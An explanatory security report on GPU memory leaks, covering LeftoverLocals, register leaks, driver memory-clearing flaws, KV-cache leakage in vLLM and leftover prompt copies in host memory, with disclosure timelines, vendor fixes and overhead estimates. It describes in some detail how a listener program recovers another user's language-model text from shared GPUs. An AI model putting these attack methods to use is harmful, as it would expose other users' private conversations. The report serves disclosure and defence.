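The listener has to be quick, because the victim's next kernel may overwrite the vector. Sorensen and Khlaaf made it faster by using few threads and copying only a small amount of memory. This is enough because compute units can't read each other's scratchpads, so each unit that works on the output layer needs its own copy of the vector, and the listener has to read only one of them.

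The reconstructed text contained four kinds of error:

- **Repeated tokens** appeared when the listener ran twice before the victim had computed another token, and so captured the same vector again.
- **Missing tokens** resulted when the listener did not run immediately after the output layer.
- **Junk tokens** appeared when the listener mistook data from another part of the model for the input to the output layer.
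- **Similar tokens** replaced the correct ones when the listener captured a slightly damaged vector. In one example, the intruder's text had "Facebook" where another company's name belonged.

Random sampling may also explain the similar tokens. Chat programs often choose at random among the highest-scoring tokens, and the captured vector doesn't record which one was chosen. An intruder who always picks the highest-scoring token would therefore sometimes get a different but plausible word, even from a perfect capture.

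Trail of Bits published no error rate. It judged the stolen text more than enough to reveal the answer, and its published example supports this for one conversation. The example does not show how often the method would succeed with other models, longer conversations or a busier GPU.

### What the attack depends on

The canary test worked with ordinary drivers and required only that two programs share a GPU. The language-model attack had additional requirements, some of which would be hard to meet elsewhere.

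The intruder must be able to obtain the weights of the victim's model. If the model is private, the intruder could still capture the input vector but would have no output matrix to multiply it by.

The researchers also changed the victim's software. The original llama.cpp routine for multiplying the matrix by the vector stored partial sums in local memory, rather than the whole vector, and combined them at the end. Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with a routine that keeps the whole vector there, following common advice for fast GPU code. The demonstration therefore does not show that an unmodified copy of llama.cpp would have leaked its answers in this way.

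They wrote that a more complex method based on linear algebra could achieve the same result without the change, but they did not demonstrate it. The idea is plausible because each partial sum combines known weights with unknown numbers from the vector, so an intruder who captured enough different sums could in principle solve for the vector. This would take many more captures than reading the vector directly, and they would all have to come from the same token.

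The victim was also holding an interactive chat, with the model producing one token at a time for one person. A commercial service usually processes requests from many users together, so its output layer would multiply the weights by a matrix of many users' vectors, and the GPU might split that matrix into tiles. Searching for the researchers' simple pattern might then fail, and the intruder would have to separate one user's data from another's.

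Finally, the listener has to run at the same time as the victim's program. Unlike a program that reads leftover global memory, it cannot recover the conversation the next day, because other kernels will have overwritten the scratchpads many times by then.

These limits apply only to one demonstration. Image processing and scientific programs also use on-chip local memory heavily, and Trail of Bits expected similar attacks on them to be possible. An attacker would first have to study the victim's GPU code to learn what it stores in local memory. The researchers also used the leak as a covert channel, with one program writing a message in local memory for another to read. Unlike most covert channels, this one carries the actual data and does not rely on timing.

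A listener can run continuously with almost no obvious slowdown, so victims would have difficulty noticing it. Users also generally don't know whether their software puts sensitive data in on-chip local memory, because the relevant code is often deep inside a math library.

### Clouds, shared servers and personal devices

Sorensen and Khlaaf thought customers of the largest cloud providers were unlikely to be exposed. They expected companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to give each customer a dedicated GPU, which leaves no other tenant to run a listener. In their slides, they stated more firmly that neither company's cloud lets several tenants share a GPU.

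The researchers argued that when providers divide a GPU among virtual machines, products such as NVIDIA's vGPU and AMD's MxGPU partition the chip physically, so tenants don't share local memory. This is true only if each virtual machine has its own compute units. If virtual machines take turns on the same units, data can leak between them unless something clears the local memory at each turn. AMD later issued separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on two of its data-centre GPUs, the MI210 and the MI300X, which suggests that virtualisation alone had not been enough to prevent them.

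The researchers said they had no conclusive evidence about commercial clouds, because providers reveal little about how they set up their GPUs. They observed the leak on Linux servers with several users and on desktop computers running Windows and macOS. It also crossed from one Docker container to another, because programs in different containers still send their kernels to the same physical GPU, and containers don't clear its scratchpads.

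A university or company server where several people share one GPU is therefore closer to the tested conditions than a dedicated cloud machine. On a cluster that gives each job its own GPU, an attacker in another job could not run a listener between the victim's kernels.

On phones, the researchers generally could not run a listener in the background while another app used the GPU. The attack worked if the two apps were side by side on the screen or if the user switched quickly from the victim's app to the listener. The researchers also wrote a listener for WebGPU, the browser interface that initialises memory before use, but it read only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces. They warned that a compiler bug might defeat this protection and preferred a fix at a lower level, such as the driver.

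### Disclosure and the first responses

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023, and CERT/CC began contacting GPU vendors three days later. Publication was planned for 11 December, but in November Trail of Bits moved it to 16 January because vendors had asked for more time. This gave them 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes, instead of the usual 90.

The researchers also informed the Khronos Group, the industry body that maintains the OpenCL and Vulkan standards. The Vulkan specification requires GPU software to respect the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory, and Trail of Bits concluded that several platforms clearly violated this requirement. Without it, one could argue that a GPU that returns old data breaks no rule, because a program that reads unwritten memory is not guaranteed any particular result. Khronos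 welcomed the research and said it was considering changes to its specifications and conformance tests. Sorensen disclosed that he had been an invited member of the group since 2019.

The makers' responses by the time of publication varied widely:

- **NVIDIA** confirmed on 29 September 2023 that the flaw did not affect its devices. Arm also said that its GPUs were unaffected.
- **Imagination** had supplied a fix to its customers in December 2023, in version 23.3 of its driver development kit. Imagination Technologies included the flaw in its public list of driver vulnerabilities for January 2024.
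- **Qualcomm** had released new firmware for some devices. SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’* reported that it covered the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, while the older GPU in the Snapdragon 835, one of the chips that had leaked in the survey, might still be vulnerable.
- **Apple** did not respond until three days before publication, when it confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. In a new test on 10 January, the iPad Air no longer leaked but the MacBook Air with the M2 chip still did.
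- **AMD** confirmed that its devices were still vulnerable.

Software companies were also involved because they distribute GPU drivers with their operating systems. Google planned to release ChromeOS updates with protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs on the day of publication. Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "by design" and closed the case.

AMD had no fix ready in January 2024. ITPro reported that the company planned a new operating mode that would stop processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clear local memory between them. Administrators would have to turn it on. AMD aimed to release the mode by March but began the rollout in May.

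## Data left in registers

Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), of the Technical University of Berlin, showed in *Whispering Pixels* that one program could read values another had left in a GPU's registers. They published on 16 January 2024, the day Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a similar leak from a different part of the GPU. They found the register leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA, although NVIDIA had reported that LeftoverLocals did not affect its products.

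### How a program reads a register it never wrote

A compiled GPU program refers to registers by number. When a kernel starts, the GPU's firmware assigns physical cells to the kernel's threads and links the register numbers to those cells. If a thread copies a register to global memory before writing anything to that register, and nothing has cleared the cell, the copy contains whatever the previous kernel left there, even if that kernel belonged to another program. The register-spilling leak that Di Pietro and colleagues found in 2013 is different because it exposed global memory.

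Ordinary source code did not trigger the leak, because the compilers that Pustelnik and colleagues examined did not produce a read of an old register even when a program used a variable before giving it a value. The researchers therefore compiled a placeholder program and altered the resulting machine code. This takes more skill than writing the few lines of code needed for LeftoverLocals, but it requires no special privileges. Web pages could not exploit the leak through WebGL, a browser graphics interface, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari set registers to zero first.

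The three makers' GPUs leaked different data. On Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the intruder could read any value left in a register, including intermediate results. On NVIDIA GPUs, it could read only values that the victim's kernel had just written to memory, and only those from half of each warp, a group of 32 threads that run together. Pustelnik and colleagues attribute this to the hardware writing to memory in two batches of 16 threads, though they name the second half of the warp as the source in one passage and the first half in another. The leaked values could also have come from a buffer between the registers and memory, which the experiments do not rule out.

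The restriction on NVIDIA GPUs gives AI programs little protection. Pustelnik and colleagues found that two AI frameworks, PyTorch and tinygrad, ran each layer of a network as a separate kernel. Each layer therefore had to write its output to memory for the next layer to use, which exposed that output to the leak.

### Why the leak is hard to steer

An intruder can capture a particular value only if their kernel runs on the same compute unit as the victim's, immediately after it. No programming interface lets a user choose the unit. Pustelnik and colleagues found that all the GPUs they tested assigned thread blocks to compute units in rotation, so an intruder could improve the odds by launching enough threads to occupy every unit.

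The number of thread blocks also affected leakage. On the Apple and NVIDIA GPUs, data leaked fastest when the intruder launched as many blocks as the victim. On the NVIDIA card, an intruder with 8 or 16 blocks recovered nothing from a victim with 64, for unknown reasons related to the scheduler.

The firmware can also map the same register number to different cells in different programs. On the Qualcomm GPU the mapping was stable, so an intruder could recover the contents of a particular register in the victim's program by reading the register with the same number. On Apple's GPUs the researchers found no pattern, and values from two neighbouring registers were unlikely to appear next to each other in the leaked data. On NVIDIA's GPUs the choice of register made little difference, because any unwritten register revealed nearly all the data that leaked.

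The intruder recovers many short runs of numbers. The values within each run are in the right order, but the intruder generally does not know how the runs fit together or which program each came from. Reassembling them requires knowledge of the victim's program and some recognisable structure in its data. Pustelnik and colleagues had no solution for data without such structure.

### Devices and leak rates

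The researchers tested four devices. To measure how fast data could leak, they used the registers as a covert channel. The sender put a marker, a counter and part of a message into registers, and the receiver searched the leftover values for the marker. The table gives the highest rate for each maker in megabits per second (Mb/s).

| GPU maker | Devices tested | Message data received | All leftover data read |
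|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | MacBook Air with M1 chip, iPhone X | 413 Mb/s | 82,200 Mb/s |
| NVIDIA | Desktop PC with GeForce RTX 2070 | 240 Mb/s | 4,400 Mb/s |
| Qualcomm | Samsung Galaxy A52 with Adreno 618 | 19 Mb/s | 246 Mb/s |

The NVIDIA rate for message data is about 30 megabytes per second. These rates are upper limits for an attack on a single program, since a real victim would not cooperate. The figures in the last column are much larger mainly because the GPUs were also drawing the screen, so most of the leftover values were unrelated to the message. A cluster GPU usually doesn't draw a screen, so much of this noise would be absent. The Qualcomm rates were low because the phone's software was slow to prepare each kernel, not because its registers held little data.

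### Pixels from another app

The first demonstration was an attack on graphics, in which Pustelnik and colleagues aimed to read pixel colours from registers. This would get around the requirement on phones and laptops that an app ask the user's permission before it records the screen.

A GPU runs a small program called a fragment shader to calculate the colour of each pixel. Many mobile GPUs divide an app's window into tiles and draw each tile on one compute unit. The researchers first wrote a shader that stored each pixel's coordinates as its colour. They then used the leftover values to work out which thread had drawn which pixel, so they could put the pixels of a leaked tile in the right places.

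They recognised pixel data by its transparency value, which is 1.0 for an opaque pixel and so appears at regular intervals among the leftover numbers. They could not tell which of the other values were red, green or blue, so they reconstructed the picture in greyscale. They ordered the tiles with an existing algorithm for solving jigsaw puzzles, which tries many arrangements and combines the parts that fit. They illustrated the method with shader code for an Apple GPU but gave no success rate.

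### Intermediate values of an image-recognition network

In the second demonstration, the victim was a small neural network that classified 28-by-28-pixel images. Its first layer applied eight filters to the image, and each produced a slightly altered copy, so an intruder who captured one copy could see roughly what the original looked like. The researchers ran the network only once, so the intruder had a single chance.

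Each filter's output had 576 values, one for each thread. On the Qualcomm phone, the intruder could recover 256 of them in a row, already in order:

256 ÷ 576 = 44.4%

Parts of the image were clearly visible, although the captured values came from an intermediate step of the filter and differed slightly from its final output.

On the RTX 2070, the intruder obtained runs of 16 values with a gap of 16 after each, so at most half of the output could leak. The order of the runs was unknown, but the rows of the image were shorter than a warp, so runs from neighbouring rows overlapped by eight columns. Pustelnik and colleagues arranged the runs so that the overlapping pixels differed as little as possible. They published a reconstructed image but no measure of its accuracy.

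### Text from a language model

In the third demonstration, the researchers attacked GPT-2, an openly available OpenAI language model, running in tinygrad on the NVIDIA card. They targeted the model's first step, which turns text into numbers.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one as a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. It adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text, from 1 to 1,024. For token *t* at position *p*, the result is

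*v*(*t*, *p*) = *E*(*t*) + *P*(*p*)

where *E* and *P* are tables of weights that anyone can download. The number of possible results is therefore

50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168

An intruder can calculate these vectors in advance and compare them with the leftover data. Pustelnik and colleagues built a lookup table that listed, for each number, the tokens and positions whose vectors contained it. They examined the leaked data in runs of 16 numbers. If all 16 appeared in the same vector, in the right order, the match identified both a token and its position in the text, so the runs did not need to arrive in order.

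The researchers reported 100% accuracy, with no false or missing tokens, but did not say how many tokens they tested. Reconstruction took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer, and the intruder could copy the data first and do this later. Building a lookup table for the first 30 positions took eight minutes. A table for all 1,024 positions would have to cover about 34 times as many vectors.

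In the LeftoverLocals demonstration, the intruder recovered only the chatbot's answers, with some errors. The register attack could in principle reveal the user's questions too, because the first step of GPT-2 processes the prompt as well as each token the model generates. Like LeftoverLocals, it requires the victim's model to be available to the intruder. The match also has to be exact, so the attack would fail against a private model with different embeddings.

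Pustelnik and colleagues did not test the attack on much larger models, but they argued that it would work because those models all use some form of embedding. The argument is plausible for models whose software writes the embeddings to memory as a separate step, but the lookup table would have to match the way each model handles positions.

### Why NVIDIA passed one test and failed the other

NVIDIA's statement about LeftoverLocals does not conflict with these results. CERT/CC describes that flaw as affecting local memory, and a GPU can clear local memory without clearing its registers.

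The timing supports this reading. The Berlin researchers told NVIDIA about the register leak in July 2023, two months before the company said it was unaffected by LeftoverLocals. That statement covered only the flaw that Trail of Bits had reported.

The two studies also used different NVIDIA cards. The RTX 4070, whose scratchpads returned only zeros, is two generations newer than the RTX 2070, whose registers leaked. Neither team published results for both kinds of memory on the same card, so the newer card might also clear its registers, or the older one might also leak from its scratchpads.

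### Possible fixes and the vendors' responses

A program can protect itself on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs by zeroing its registers before it finishes, but Pustelnik and colleagues found that this does not work on NVIDIA GPUs. They suggested that operating systems could reject any GPU program that reads a register before writing to it, or could let only a trusted service compile GPU code. The simplest fix would be for the firmware to clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. Only the GPU's maker can make this change, because GPUs typically load only the maker's firmware.

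By January 2024, Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm had all reproduced the leak and told the researchers that they were working on fixes.

**Apple** appears to have fixed newer chips but not the M1. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republished another researcher's account of a test on an M1 MacBook Air with macOS 26.3.1. One app loaded a random 128-bit secret into GPU registers, and a second app, which the operating system was supposed to isolate from the first, recovered it in all 20 trials. The second app did not find the secret when it ran alone. Apple objected to the flaw's inclusion in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to the summary in MITRE's *CVE-2026-49269* (2026), Apple replied that the behaviour affects only "legacy hardware" and that current chips prevent it. MITRE, which oversees the catalogue, published the entry in June 2026 but marked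 it as disputed.

NVIDIA may have issued a fix for the register leak. On its acknowledgements page, it credits Frederik Pustelnik with reporting CVE-2024-0093. The page does not describe the flaw, so the credit alone does not show whether it was the register leak or which GPUs received a fix.

**AMD** was not part of the study, but in August 2024 it published a bulletin in response, AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*. The company gave the flaw the number CVE-2024-21969 and rated it medium in severity. Its fixes cover gaming cards, laptop chips and these data-centre GPUs:

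| Data-centre GPU | Fix for leaks between virtual machines | Fix without virtual machines, or within one |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI210 | Driver 7.0.5 and new firmware, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| Instinct MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| Instinct MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| Instinct MI300X | Driver update, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |

ROCm is AMD's software platform for GPU computing. AMD's operating mode that clears registers is off by default, so updating alone is not enough to prevent leaks.

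AMD describes the leaked information as "left-over pixel data", but a register holds a number from a neural network in the same way as a pixel colour. AMD also includes its Instinct GPUs, which are made for computing rather than drawing images. This suggests that the risk is not limited to pixels.

AMD (2026) later disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-0427, in the firmware of several data-centre GPUs, including the MI210, MI300X and MI325X. The firmware did not properly clean up "shared register resources", which could let an administrator of one virtual machine access those left by another. AMD had released fixes in June 2025. It did not say which registers it meant, and the term can also refer to registers that control the hardware, so this may not be the same kind of leak.

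### What carries over to cluster GPUs

The pixel attack matters little for most clusters, whose jobs rarely draw anything on a screen. Clusters also don't generally use the Apple and Qualcomm chips in the study. The RTX 2070 experiments are more relevant because they recovered data from neural networks, a common cluster workload, on a GPU made by Nvidia, which supplies many clusters.

The RTX 2070 is a gaming card. Pustelnik and colleagues said they chose NVIDIA for the language-model attack because large models need data-centre GPUs, but they did not test one. NVIDIA's T4, a data-centre card of the same generation, would be an obvious card to test next. About the H100, the researchers noted only that NVIDIA's published documents on its confidential-computing features did not seem to mention any protection against register leaks, which does not show that the H100 leaks. The evidence for AMD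 is stronger because the company's own bulletin lists specific data-centre GPUs that need a fix, although it includes no test results.

The demonstrations also required the victim and the intruder to use the GPU during the same period. The experiments did not test whether register values survive the end of a job, which matters on a GPU that serves one job at a time. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, state that a previous job's data remains in GPU memory and registers, and they clear the GPUs between jobs on the supercomputers they run at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They report this as operators and do not measure how much register data survives.

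## How GPU memory is cleared and where clearing fails

Software or firmware can clear GPU memory at several points, from the last instructions of a kernel to a reset of the whole GPU. Clearing at any one of these points misses some kinds of memory, so a GPU that reliably clears its scratchpads may still leak data from global memory, or vice versa.

| When clearing happens | Who does it | What it can miss |
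|---|---|---|
| Inside a kernel, before it ends | The programmer or the compiler | Kernels that crash, and library code nobody has changed |
| Between kernels or between users | The driver or the firmware | Global memory |
| When a program frees global memory | The driver | On-chip memory, and memory the program keeps for its own reuse |
| When a program allocates global memory | The driver | On-chip memory, and global memory that a program receives by another route |
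| When a process ends | The driver or the program's runtime library | On-chip data that another user read earlier, and servers that run for weeks |
| At a GPU reset | The firmware and the driver | Anything that leaked before the reset, and global memory on some cards |

### Clearing inside the kernel

A kernel can protect its own data by writing zeros over its scratchpad before it finishes. Trail of Bits suggested this to users in January 2024, when several GPU makers had no complete fix for LeftoverLocals. Zeroing works on GPUs that switch between users only when a kernel ends, because the next user's kernel then reads only zeros.

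Few users can add clearing instructions in practice, because they would have to change every kernel that uses on-chip local memory, and many of those kernels are deep inside mathematical libraries. The compiler may also remove the clearing instructions, since nothing later in the kernel reads the zeros. This is hard to check because GPU software seldom stores the final machine code as a separate file and few tools can analyse it. A kernel that crashes partway through also never runs the clearing instructions.

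A compiler could add the clearing automatically. WebGPU does something similar when it initialises local memory for web pages, and it also checks that each kernel stays within its arrays. Trail of Bits notes that these checks cause significant overhead. They stop a web page from reading leftover data, but an ordinary OpenCL program on the same machine isn't subject to them and could still read what the web page left behind.

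### Clearing between kernels: the flaw in Mesa

The driver can clear on-chip memory itself after each kernel. Mesa's driver for AMD GPUs did this by queuing a second kernel that wrote zeros. If a listener's kernel was already in the queue, it ran before the clearing kernel and copied the data.

Trail of Bits concluded that the computation and the clearing have to be atomic, meaning no other kernel can run between them. A faster clearing kernel would not help, because the listener runs before clearing starts.

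### AMD's isolation mode

AMD's fix for LeftoverLocals is an operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears on-chip storage whenever the GPU switches processes. Both parts are necessary. If two processes ran side by side, a compute unit could pass from one to the other whenever a thread block finished, so there would be no single moment at which to clear the on-chip storage.

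In the isolation mode described in the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, all graphics and compute processes take turns on the GPU. Between turns, the GPU runs a "cleaner shader", a small program that clears the local memory and general-purpose registers. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, the firmware of the GPU's command processor, the unit that starts kernels, uses the shader between processes. This should close the gap that Mesa left, because the clearing is part of the switch between processes rather than a separate item in a queue.

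In its bulletin on LeftoverLocals, AMD mentions only that the mode clears registers, which is odd because the flaw is in local memory. The Linux documentation and an AMD engineer's description in Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* both list local memory as well as registers among what is cleared.

An administrator has to turn the mode on through a setting called `enforce_isolation`. If the GPU has several partitions, each has its own setting, so one partition can be protected while another is not. The setting is held in a Linux control file that is reset when the machine restarts, so the administrator has to apply it again each time. Administrators can also run the cleaner shader on demand. The documentation gives the example of a computer with one user at a time, where the login manager could run the shader when the user logs out.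 The shader finishes before the GPU starts any new task.

AMD recommends the same software versions for the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X as it does for the register leak. The MI210's fix for leaks between virtual machines arrived on 9 June 2025, almost 17 months after the public disclosure. For the older MI25 and MI100, AMD lists no version and tells customers to contact its engineers. As of May 2026, AMD had not revised the bulletin since 18 July 2025. It revised the companion bulletin on registers in October 2025 and February 2026, but only for consumer and embedded products, leaving the data-centre versions unchanged.

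AMD expects the mode to slow down machines where several processes would otherwise share the GPU, and expects the slowdown to grow with the number of processes. It expects the clearing itself to cause a smaller slowdown, but gives no figures for either. A cluster that already assigns each GPU to one process at a time should therefore lose little performance by turning the mode on.

### How NVIDIA's driver clears global memory

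The cleaner shader does not clear global memory, which is the driver's responsibility. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of NVIDIA's approach in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They examined the H100's confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the people who run the machine. Because part of NVIDIA's driver is open-source, they could add their own code to it and trace where requests to clear memory came from.

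The driver contains a scrubber, which overwrites memory pages when a program frees them. Normally it sends the work to a copy engine, a circuit that moves data in and out of GPU memory without occupying the compute units. In confidential-computing mode it uses a security processor called SEC2 instead, because SEC2 can check that nobody has altered the commands on their way to the GPU. The process in that mode is as follows:

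1. The driver divides the freed memory into chunks and writes a command to zero each one.
2. It signs the commands with a secret key that it shares with SEC2.
3. SEC2 checks each signature, zeros the chunk and signals that it has finished.
4. After the last chunk, the hardware also flushes its caches and signals that the whole block is clear.

Gu and colleagues found that the commands are signed but not encrypted, so someone who controls the host computer can see when the driver clears memory. They also found that the completion signals are unprotected, so the same person could tamper with them. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clear too early, although the researchers did not demonstrate a leak this way. An ordinary cluster user could not forge one, because that requires control of the host.

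This evidence comes from the driver's code, so it is better than the forum remark that NVIDIA's driver scrubs memory "for security reasons". It does not settle whether memory is cleared on ordinary clusters, most of which do not use confidential computing, because the tracing covered the SEC2 route. Gu and colleagues describe the copy-engine route as the usual one, but they did not fill memory with canary values in one process and look for them in another. They also write that the driver scrubs freed pages that "require scrubbing", without listing which pages do not.

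### How AMD's driver clears global memory

AMD's Linux driver is open source and its developers discuss changes in public, so its history shows how clearing can fail even when everyone involved intends to do it.

The amdgpu driver originally cleared memory for computing programs when they allocated it. Kuehling (2019), in *drm/amdgpu*, changed the driver to mark this memory for clearing on release instead, and gave two reasons. Memory could be reused in other ways without being cleared, so the protection was incomplete. Clearing at allocation also made programs wait for their memory, which slowed them significantly.

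A driver that clears memory on release can do so in the background while the program continues. In another patch to the same driver, Kuehling (2022) extended clearing on release to all global memory on GPUs with certain error-handling features. When such a GPU detects corrupted data, it marks the location as "poisoned", and the mark could pass to the next process unless the memory was cleared first. The patch was meant to improve reliability, but it also gave users some privacy, as error correction did on NVIDIA's older cards.

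The developers later went back to clearing on allocation for memory that programs request through the driver's graphics interface. Deucher, in *drm/amdgpu*, accepted that this slowed allocation but said it matched users' expectations better. The change also removed spikes in CPU use that clearing on release had caused.

Clearing memory at both moments would mean doing the same work twice. Another change to the driver, *drm/amdgpu*'s "clear page functionality", avoids this by recording which blocks of memory are already clear and skipping them. In May 2025 the developer Natalie Vock reported that this record was sometimes wrong. According to Vock (2025), the driver gave a program a clear block and left it marked as clear even after the program had written data there. When the program released the block, the clearing routine skipped it because of the mark. The driver could then give the block,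 with the old data still in it, to any other application.

Other developers agreed that the record was wrong but disagreed about the cause. One of them, Arunpravin Paneer Selvam, replied that the release routine always overwrote the memory without checking the mark, and that the stale mark mattered only for blocks that nobody had flagged for wiping on release. If so, the leak would be much narrower, since Vock described all memory allocated by ordinary programs as carrying that flag. The discussion includes no test in which one application recovered another's data.

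A year later, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46229 kernel* (2026), dated 28 May, described a flaw in the computing side of the driver. The driver wiped memory on release but did not clear it on allocation, so a computing program could find old data in a new buffer. This data included pieces of page tables, the driver's records of where each program's memory is. It also caused crashes, because AMD's library for communication between GPUs relied on some fields being zero when they held old values.

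This could have happened because, as another participant in the 2025 discussion, Christian König, mentioned, the driver did not wipe memory it had allocated for its own use. If so, wiping on release cleared program data but not the driver's page tables, which only clearing on allocation would have caught. Red Hat does not report that anyone recovered another user's program data, but the case shows why the 2019 change was incomplete. Clearing on release requires everything that uses memory, including the driver, to wipe it when finished, while clearing on allocation requires every allocation path to include the wipe.

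### Process exit and GPU reset

When a process ends, the driver frees all the global memory that process held and does any clearing it performs on release. This should happen even after a crash, because the driver is part of the operating system and outlives the process. Clearing by the program's own runtime library is less dependable. In the 2013 experiments, NVIDIA's runtime zeroed the scratchpads just before a process exited, so a process that is killed abruptly may leave them uncleared.

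A reset restarts the GPU, usually at an administrator's request or from a script that the scheduler runs between jobs. It ends all work on the GPU, so it is too disruptive to use for clearing memory between users who share one. A reset also does not always clear memory. On the cards that Maurice and colleagues tested in 2014, data in global memory survived a reset when error correction was off. According to Gu and colleagues, in the H100's confidential-computing mode, SEC2 deletes its encryption keys and wipes memory during a reset, before the rest of the computer can access that memory again.

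### What clearing costs

The time needed to clear global memory is roughly its capacity divided by its bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can write to it. For an H100 with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, that is

80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 0.024 seconds

In practice, clearing global memory will take somewhat longer than 24 milliseconds because no program reaches the full bandwidth, but it should stay in the tens of milliseconds. A cluster does this once per job. In a one-hour job, 24 milliseconds is less than one part in 100,000 of the running time, so speed is a poor reason not to clear global memory between jobs.

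The objections from AMD's developers concern a different situation, in which a program repeatedly allocates and frees memory while it runs. Clearing 1 GB at the same bandwidth takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so a program that did this 1,000 times a second would spend nearly a third of its time waiting.

On-chip memory is far smaller, but on a shared GPU something has to clear it at every switch between users. Each compute unit of an H100 has up to 228 KB of local memory and can write about 128 bytes to it per clock cycle:

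228 × 1,024 ÷ 128 = 1,824 cycles

At around 1.7 billion cycles per second, this takes about one microsecond. All the units can be cleared at once, so clearing the whole chip takes no longer than clearing one unit. Clearing the registers adds a little time. Stopping one program and starting the clearing code probably takes longer than the clearing itself. If the whole operation took 10 microseconds and the GPU switched users 1,000 times a second, it would use 1% of the GPU's time.

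These are estimates, and the one published measurement is higher. In 2013, Di Pietro and colleagues found that a kernel on their Tesla card took an extra 0.27 milliseconds to overwrite its own local memory, which would be 27% of the time at 1,000 switches a second. That figure may not apply to the H100, because their card was several generations older and they added the clearing to the kernel's own code. Still, the gap between 1% and 27% is a reason to measure the overhead on the actual hardware before deciding whether it is acceptable.

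### Memory reused inside one process

All the driver's methods separate one process from another. They do not stop data from passing between users inside a single process, because the memory still belongs to the same process.

Many AI programs keep GPU memory they have finished with and reuse it for the next memory request. PyTorch, for example, normally does this because requesting memory from the driver each time would be slow. This is harmless when the process belongs to one user, but an inference server, which runs a language model for many people, may handle thousands of users in one process.

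Such a server keeps a KV cache for each conversation. The cache stores what the model has computed from the text so far, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The server divides GPU memory into blocks, assigns some to each conversation and reassigns them when the conversation ends. It normally writes new data to a block before reading from it, so the old contents do not leak. A bug, or an attacker who has taken over the server, can cause it to read the old contents first.

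*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a leak between two users' conversations in vLLM, a popular inference server. A known vulnerability in older versions of vLLM lets an attacker run code on the server. The attack used it to replace the function that looks up a conversation's memory blocks with one that always returned the first conversation's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same time, both received a reply beginning "Hello, Alice!" The GPU ran only legitimate kernels, but the replacement function gave them the wrong addresses.

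Clearing memory on release would not have prevented this leak, because Alice's conversation was still in progress and her data was therefore not residual. Clearing would help if the same wrong lookup returned blocks from a conversation that had ended, which could happen just as easily.

Their defence, GIFT, tracks who owns each region of GPU memory. The server can no longer use the GPU directly. It sends its requests to a separate program, the monitor, which runs in its own virtual machine and does the following:

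- It keeps a record of the owner of each region, such as one block of a KV cache.
- It launches only kernels that the developers have analysed beforehand, so it knows which inputs affect which outputs.
- Before each launch, it refuses any kernel that would mix two users' data.
- It encrypts each result with the key of the user who owns it before returning it to the server.

GIFT protects leftover data by blocking access to it rather than overwriting it. When the server releases a region, the monitor deletes the region's ownership records and blocks any kernel from reading memory that has no recorded owner. The old values stay in memory until new data replaces them, but no permitted kernel can read them. The restriction to known kernels should also block a LeftoverLocals-style listener, at least if an attacker tries to launch it through the server.

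On a machine with NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced the number of requests vLLM could process by at most 4.1%. A version for confidential computing on an H100 reduced it by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Those two figures include the overhead of confidential computing itself. GIFT added at most 2.4% overhead compared with a server that already used confidential computing.

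GIFT is a research system, and developers have to work out the rules for each kernel partly by hand. Shi and colleagues had covered 29 families of kernels. Some companies do not release their kernels' source code, so the rules for those kernels would be approximate and might miss a leak. GIFT does not address side channels. Operators who find it impractical can instead run a separate server process for each tenant, which restores the driver's protections but needs more memory.

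### Copies in the host computer's memory

A prompt passes through the host computer's memory before it reaches the GPU, and clearing the GPU does not remove the copies left in host memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured this in programs for running language models on a user's own machine. They put a random canary value in each prompt and searched the server's memory after the model had answered.

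A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. The server copied the text into buffers while decoding the request, inserting it into a template and preparing it for the model, then released the buffers without overwriting them. After 12 users took turns on one server, the researchers could recover 110 copies of text from 11 of them.

They then changed the server to overwrite some of these buffers and to zero the KV cache after use. The number of copies fell to 78, and the recovered text fell by 69%, from about 10.8 MB to 3.4 MB. But they could still recover text from 11 of the 12 users, since one surviving copy of a prompt is enough to expose it.

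Finding every copy to erase was difficult, but zeroing the KV cache had a negligible effect on response time. Over 50 requests for each of four models, the average response time changed by less than 0.6%, and for one model it was slightly shorter. The main experiments ran the models on the CPU, so they do not directly measure the slowdown on a GPU, but the bandwidth estimate above suggests that it would be small there too.

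Ibrahim and colleagues found that data remained in host memory even when one model ran partly on an NVIDIA GPU. They found nine canary values there after one request and 16 after two more. The first nine were still there after ten idle seconds. After the server process ended, they found none in the memory areas they examined, but they did not check whether the physical memory had been overwritten.

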